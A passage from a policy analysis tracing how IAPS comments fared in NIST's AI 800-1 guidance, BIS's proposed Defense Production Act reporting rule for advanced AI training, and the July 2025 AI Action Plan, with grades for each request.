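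None of the changes can be traced to IAPS alone. AISI greatly expanded the part on affordances, but it could have done so on the basis of its own results. It was running its own tests with tools that autumn, and the January draft cites those tests as evidence that tools improve performance. AISI did not adopt IAPS's most distinctive request, a separate objective on responding to misuse.

The evidence that AISI knew IAPS's earlier research is stronger. Both drafts cite *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an IAPS paper that proposes an incident response framework for advanced AI models. The citation supports the recommendation to plan for new kinds of misuse. It was already in the July draft, so IAPS's comment cannot have prompted it. No other endnote among the January draft's 111 names IAPS.

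### The status of AI 800-1

A second round of comments followed in early 2025. CDT (2025) appreciated that AISI had stated the guidance's limited scope more explicitly. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The January 2025 draft is the latest known version of AI 800-1, and it is unclear whether CAISI intends to finish it. A final version would need some revision because the draft takes its definition of a dual-use foundation model from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked the same month. AISI had also based the guidance on the National AI Initiative Act, so revoking the order did not by itself prevent NIST from continuing the work.

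In March 2026, NIST published a report on one of the subjects IAPS raised, monitoring AI systems after deployment (NIST AI 800-4; NIST 2026). The report describes best practices, validated methods and common terminology in this area as still at an early stage. This supports IAPS's view that developers needed more guidance, but it also suggests why AISI might have found detailed guidance hard to write.

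AI 800-4 covers monitoring for more than misuse. It includes checking that a system works reliably in the real world and tracking unforeseen outputs and drift, a gradual change in how a system performs. Such monitoring might reveal an attack, but a system can also work as intended while helping someone do harm. AI 800-4 therefore overlaps with IAPS's request on monitoring but does not replace the guidance on misuse. NIST's January 2026 request for views on AI agents is relevant to affordances because agents use tools, but it did not offer guidance.

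## The BIS reporting rule and the 2025 AI Action Plan

Unlike NIST's voluntary guidance, the rule BIS proposed on September 11, 2024, would have required a small number of companies to report quarterly to the government on their most advanced AI work. IAPS asked for four changes to it in October. In March 2025, IAPS sent the new Trump administration a much broader set of recommendations for its AI Action Plan.

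### A survey rule under the Defense Production Act

Executive Order 14110 required the Department of Commerce to collect the reports under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War era that lets the President prepare US industry to support national defense. Section 705 of the Act lets the government demand information from companies, including for studies of what an industry can supply.

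In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), BIS said it expected makers of military equipment and security software to build on dual-use foundation models. It reasoned that the government therefore needed to know who was developing the models, how reliable and well protected they were, and what an enemy could do with them.

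BIS's proposed reporting rule was a domestic survey rule. BIS's export controls are in the Export Administration Regulations, which determine what companies need a license to send abroad. BIS planned to put the reporting rule in its defense industrial base regulations, which the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* lists separately. A company would have had to report a large training run even if the model never left the country. The rule would not have let BIS stop the run or block the model's release.

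Some critics objected to basing the rule on the Act. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) explains that the government had mainly used section 705 for one-time surveys, including one on AI in 1994, whereas the new reports would continue indefinitely. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the Act is for emergencies and should not serve purposes unrelated to defense production. Bullock considered this a weak legal argument because Congress had widened the Act's definition of national defense to include homeland security and critical infrastructure. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly.

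### Who would report, and on what

Either of two activities would have triggered the duty to report:

- training a model with more than 10^26 operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication;
- acquiring, developing or possessing a computing cluster with a network faster than 300 gigabits per second between its machines and a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

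The order defined a cluster as machines in a single data center with a network speed of 100 gigabits per second. BIS raised the speed and dropped the single-data-center condition. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, for which the order had set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Each would have emailed BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing the covered activities it planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover:

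- training activities and the security around them;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done in response;
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

BIS could add topics of its own. It had already collected similar information once, through a mandatory survey that it issued in January 2024.

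The thresholds drew criticism because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar argued for the Center for Data Innovation that the thresholds could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. Supporters of the rule accepted part of this criticism. Encode Justice, a youth organization that works on AI policy, called compute thresholds probably the best available measure of risk in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, but wanted BIS to revise them twice a year. MIRI also asked for regular updates in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), since better algorithms and further training can make a model more capable without much more computation.

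### A training run between two reports

The two thresholds together show how much could happen within one quarter. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in:

10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training does not reach a cluster's theoretical maximum. At 40% of that maximum, the same run would take about 29 days, still less than a third of a calendar quarter.

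Suppose a company files its April 15 notice with no large run planned, then starts one on May 1. At full use, the run ends around May 12. The company first reports it in the notice due on July 15. If BIS sends its questions that day, the answers are due on August 14, three months after the model was finished.

The delay would usually have been shorter, because most large runs take months to plan and BIS would have seen them in an earlier notice. BIS would also have known about the cluster. The quarterly schedule was weakest for late decisions and abilities the developer did not expect.

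### IAPS's four requests

IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* sought a larger role for outside evaluators, civil society groups and other public bodies.

IAPS wanted BIS to accept voluntary reports from individual employees and third parties, because the proposed rule relied on companies to report on themselves. An outside tester who found a dangerous ability could then tell BIS directly. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Chaudhry (2024) made a fuller case for a confidential employee channel in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*. Employees are likely to notice dangerous abilities first, but they may fear retaliation or disagree with their company's account of the results. Such a channel would also attract mistaken reports, so BIS would have needed staff who could check them.

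IAPS also asked BIS to change the schedule to capture sudden breakthroughs, and to request reports between the quarterly dates when necessary. This was a common request. MIRI wanted extra reports on significant unexpected developments, and Chaudhry wanted companies to report unforeseen abilities within a week. Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to ask questions in the two weeks before or after a large training run begins, and in the two weeks before a release. It cited news reports that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a model, and that the team concluded after the release that the model was unsafe. On a quarterly schedule, BIS might have waited two and a half months to learn of this.

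BIS arguably already had the power to ask for extra information, as its January 2024 survey suggests. But it could not ask about breakthroughs it had not heard of, so requiring companies to report breakthroughs would have given it more information.

Businesses wanted fewer reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for one a year and argued that BIS had underestimated the work, which would involve engineers, red teams, business planners and lawyers. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined. The Chamber divided this by 15 companies and concluded that BIS expected each to spend at most 333 hours. That figure is the lowest possible average, because each company's share would be larger if fewer had to report. With five companies, for example, it would be 1,000 hours. The Chamber's members still thought the estimate was too low. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked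 for reports every six months and more time to answer questions.

BIS could have reconciled these positions by requiring fewer routine reports while still asking for prompt notice of sudden advances. Requiring only annual reports would have greatly worsened the problem IAPS raised.

IAPS asked for a process in which many parties would develop and refine standards for what companies report. Under the proposed rule, BIS would have set the form of the answers in its instructions to each company. Without common standards, BIS might have been unable to compare the companies' red-teaming results, a problem IAPS had raised with NIST in February. Chaudhry proposed that the reports include specific information, such as the testers' expertise and conflicts of interest, the raw data and any unusual results. The Chamber also wanted BIS to consult, but mentioned only companies and organizations that the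 rule might cover.

IAPS's most ambitious request was for BIS to set clear criteria for sharing the safety and security information it received with other bodies. To handle larger volumes, BIS could tag groups of reports on a particular issue and share them with chosen recipients for a set period. Eventually, it might become a clearing house that sorts reports and sends them to whoever needs to act.

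The Defense Production Act would have made sharing the survey information difficult, because it prohibits disclosing confidential information unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. This would probably have limited sharing with companies or researchers more than sharing with other federal agencies. The Chamber wanted strict confidentiality, including an exemption from public records requests. MIRI suggested several tiers of confidentiality, which could have allowed some sharing while protecting the most sensitive details.

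### What happened to the rule

Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version soon unless the next administration changed course. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The revocation ended the instruction to collect the reports and removed the source of the rule's thresholds, but it did not affect the Defense Production Act or the 2012 order that delegates the Act's information-gathering powers to the Department of Commerce, so BIS could have tried to rewrite the rule under those authorities.

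Official records do not show a clear end to the proposal. The spring 2025 edition of the government's regulatory agenda, a periodic list of rules in progress, still listed it under "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). Agencies can leave dormant rules on the agenda, so the entry does not prove that BIS was still working on it.

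In August 2025, BIS sought to renew its general clearance for industrial surveys, which it had planned to use for the AI reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base* (2025) cites section 705 but does not mention AI reporting. BIS was keeping its ability to survey companies but gave no sign that it would use that ability to collect AI reports.

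The next agenda came out in early July 2026, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026). The Department of Commerce's statement of priorities for fiscal year 2026 names three main actions for BIS, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones, but not the reporting rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* does not list the rule as withdrawn, but it covers only rules affecting international trade.

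No final rule or notice of withdrawal has turned up. BIS most likely abandoned the proposal without formally withdrawing it. All four of IAPS's requests are therefore graded "never tested."

California enacted some of what IAPS wanted when SB 53 became law in September 2025. The law requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents promptly, creates a way for the public to report them, and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

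### The March 2025 response

IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan*, dated March 14, 2025, was addressed to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It had three goals: build trust in American AI, deny adversaries access to advanced computing, and prepare for changes in what AI can do. The second goal was mostly about export controls, while the other two covered security, testing and the organization of government.

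On security, IAPS wanted NIST to write standards for protecting model weights that would match the two highest of RAND's five security levels, which address attacks by capable nation-states. It also wanted standards for protecting algorithms and training data. It proposed that the government designate AI and advanced computing as a critical infrastructure sector, with the Department of Homeland Security in charge, and give developers classified briefings on cyber threats. Agencies would also add weaknesses specific to AI to the national databases of software flaws.

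IAPS also proposed more public research on secure and reliable AI, including centers at the Department of Energy's laboratories and classified facilities for testing models under simulated attack. It wanted continued funding for the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power and data.

IAPS proposed an AI Center of Excellence within NIST to evaluate models with their developers, write standards and help other agencies. IAPS said the government could create the center by restructuring, moving or replacing the AI Safety Institute, as long as one body performed these functions. IAPS also wanted new evaluation standards for deception, interactions between AI agents and the automation of AI research. The National Security Agency would develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and the National Nuclear Security Administration would develop classified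 tests of their nuclear and radiological abilities.

IAPS wanted two ways to respond to sudden risks. The White House would set up a council that could quickly bring together experts from government, industry and universities. The existing TRAINS task force, through which agencies test AI for national security risks, would name the agencies responsible for responding when tests reveal dangerous abilities. The response names the US Army Intelligence Center of Excellence as one of the two bodies that should maintain TRAINS. This is probably a mistake, because the Army center has the same abbreviation, USAICoE, as the center IAPS was proposing.

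### What IAPS kept, reworded and dropped

| Proposal in 2024 | Version in March 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing, with conditions on access, independence, expertise and resources | Guidance to help companies encourage outside testing, with legal protection for good-faith researchers | Kept in a narrower form |
| Many parties develop standards for reports to BIS | NIST seeks views on how to report security-critical information | Kept, but moved to NIST |
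| Reports to BIS after sudden advances | A council of experts that can meet at short notice | Reworded |
| BIS as a possible clearing house for safety information | Named agencies coordinate responses to dangerous test results | Reworded |
| Adversary simulation, possibly with a control group | Adversarial testing throughout a model's life cycle | Reworded, without the control group |
| A channel for company staff and third parties to report to BIS | A whistleblower program for export violations only | Dropped for AI safety |
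| Company plans to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model | None | Dropped |
| Layers of defense that fail independently | None | Dropped |

IAPS's 2025 proposals on testing relied on voluntary cooperation. IAPS did not ask the administration to finish the BIS rule or replace it with another reporting requirement for AI developers. The only new reporting requirement it proposed, in its section on export controls, was for cloud providers to report their business with Chinese entities.

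In 2024 IAPS wrote mainly about preventing catastrophic harm, but in 2025 it presented many of the same measures as ways to earn customers' trust, protect American technology from theft and stay ahead of China. It also argued that better information about AI would help the government avoid unnecessary regulation. The new framing suited an administration that had just revoked Biden's order, but some of the omissions may simply be because OSTP asked for priorities for the whole government, while NIST had asked for technical advice on testing.

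### The plan of July 2025

The White House released the plan on July 23, 2025. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in it. The table compares the plan with IAPS's main requests outside export controls.

| What IAPS asked for | What the plan contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A center in NIST that evaluates advanced models with developers | CAISI leads evaluations of national security risks, in partnership with developers | Adopted |
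| More research on secure and reliable AI | A research program on interpretability, control and robustness | Adopted |
| Continued support for the National AI Research Resource | Steps to put the resource on a lasting footing | Adopted |
| Broader evaluation standards, covering deception and AI agents | Support for the science of evaluation and guidelines for agencies, without IAPS's list of abilities | Partly adopted |
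| Sharing of cyber threat information with AI developers | A center for sharing AI threat information across critical infrastructure sectors | Partly adopted |
| High security standards for model weights | Security standards for government AI data centers, and work with developers to protect their technology | Partly adopted |
| A council for sudden AI threats | AI added to existing plans for responding to cyber incidents | Partly adopted |
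| Guidance and legal protection for outside testers | A hackathon in which academics test AI systems | Not adopted |
| AI as a critical infrastructure sector | None | Not adopted |

The most important match between the plan and IAPS's comments is on a central testing body, but Commerce had settled that matter the month before, when it kept the AI Safety Institute within NIST as CAISI. The plan also uses the phrase "AI Centers of Excellence," but applies it to places where companies and researchers can try out AI tools, which is not what IAPS meant.

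The plan emphasized open models more than IAPS did. The White House wanted the government to create a supportive environment for them while letting developers decide whether to release model weights, according to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The White House also wanted to give startups and academics better access to computing power by improving the financial market for it, whereas IAPS had focused on public resources for researchers.

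The 2025 AI Action Plan does not require developers to report large training runs or dangerous model capabilities to the government. BIS's work on the plan has mainly concerned exports. Its first priority for fiscal year 2026 was a rule titled "Implementation of the AI Action Plan Through Export Controls."

Tracing any of the matches to IAPS is even harder than it was with NIST. The White House received more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee (2026), and many of IAPS's requests built on existing programs. IAPS's response also includes a notice that lets the government reuse its contents without attribution, so the government might not credit IAPS even for direct borrowing.
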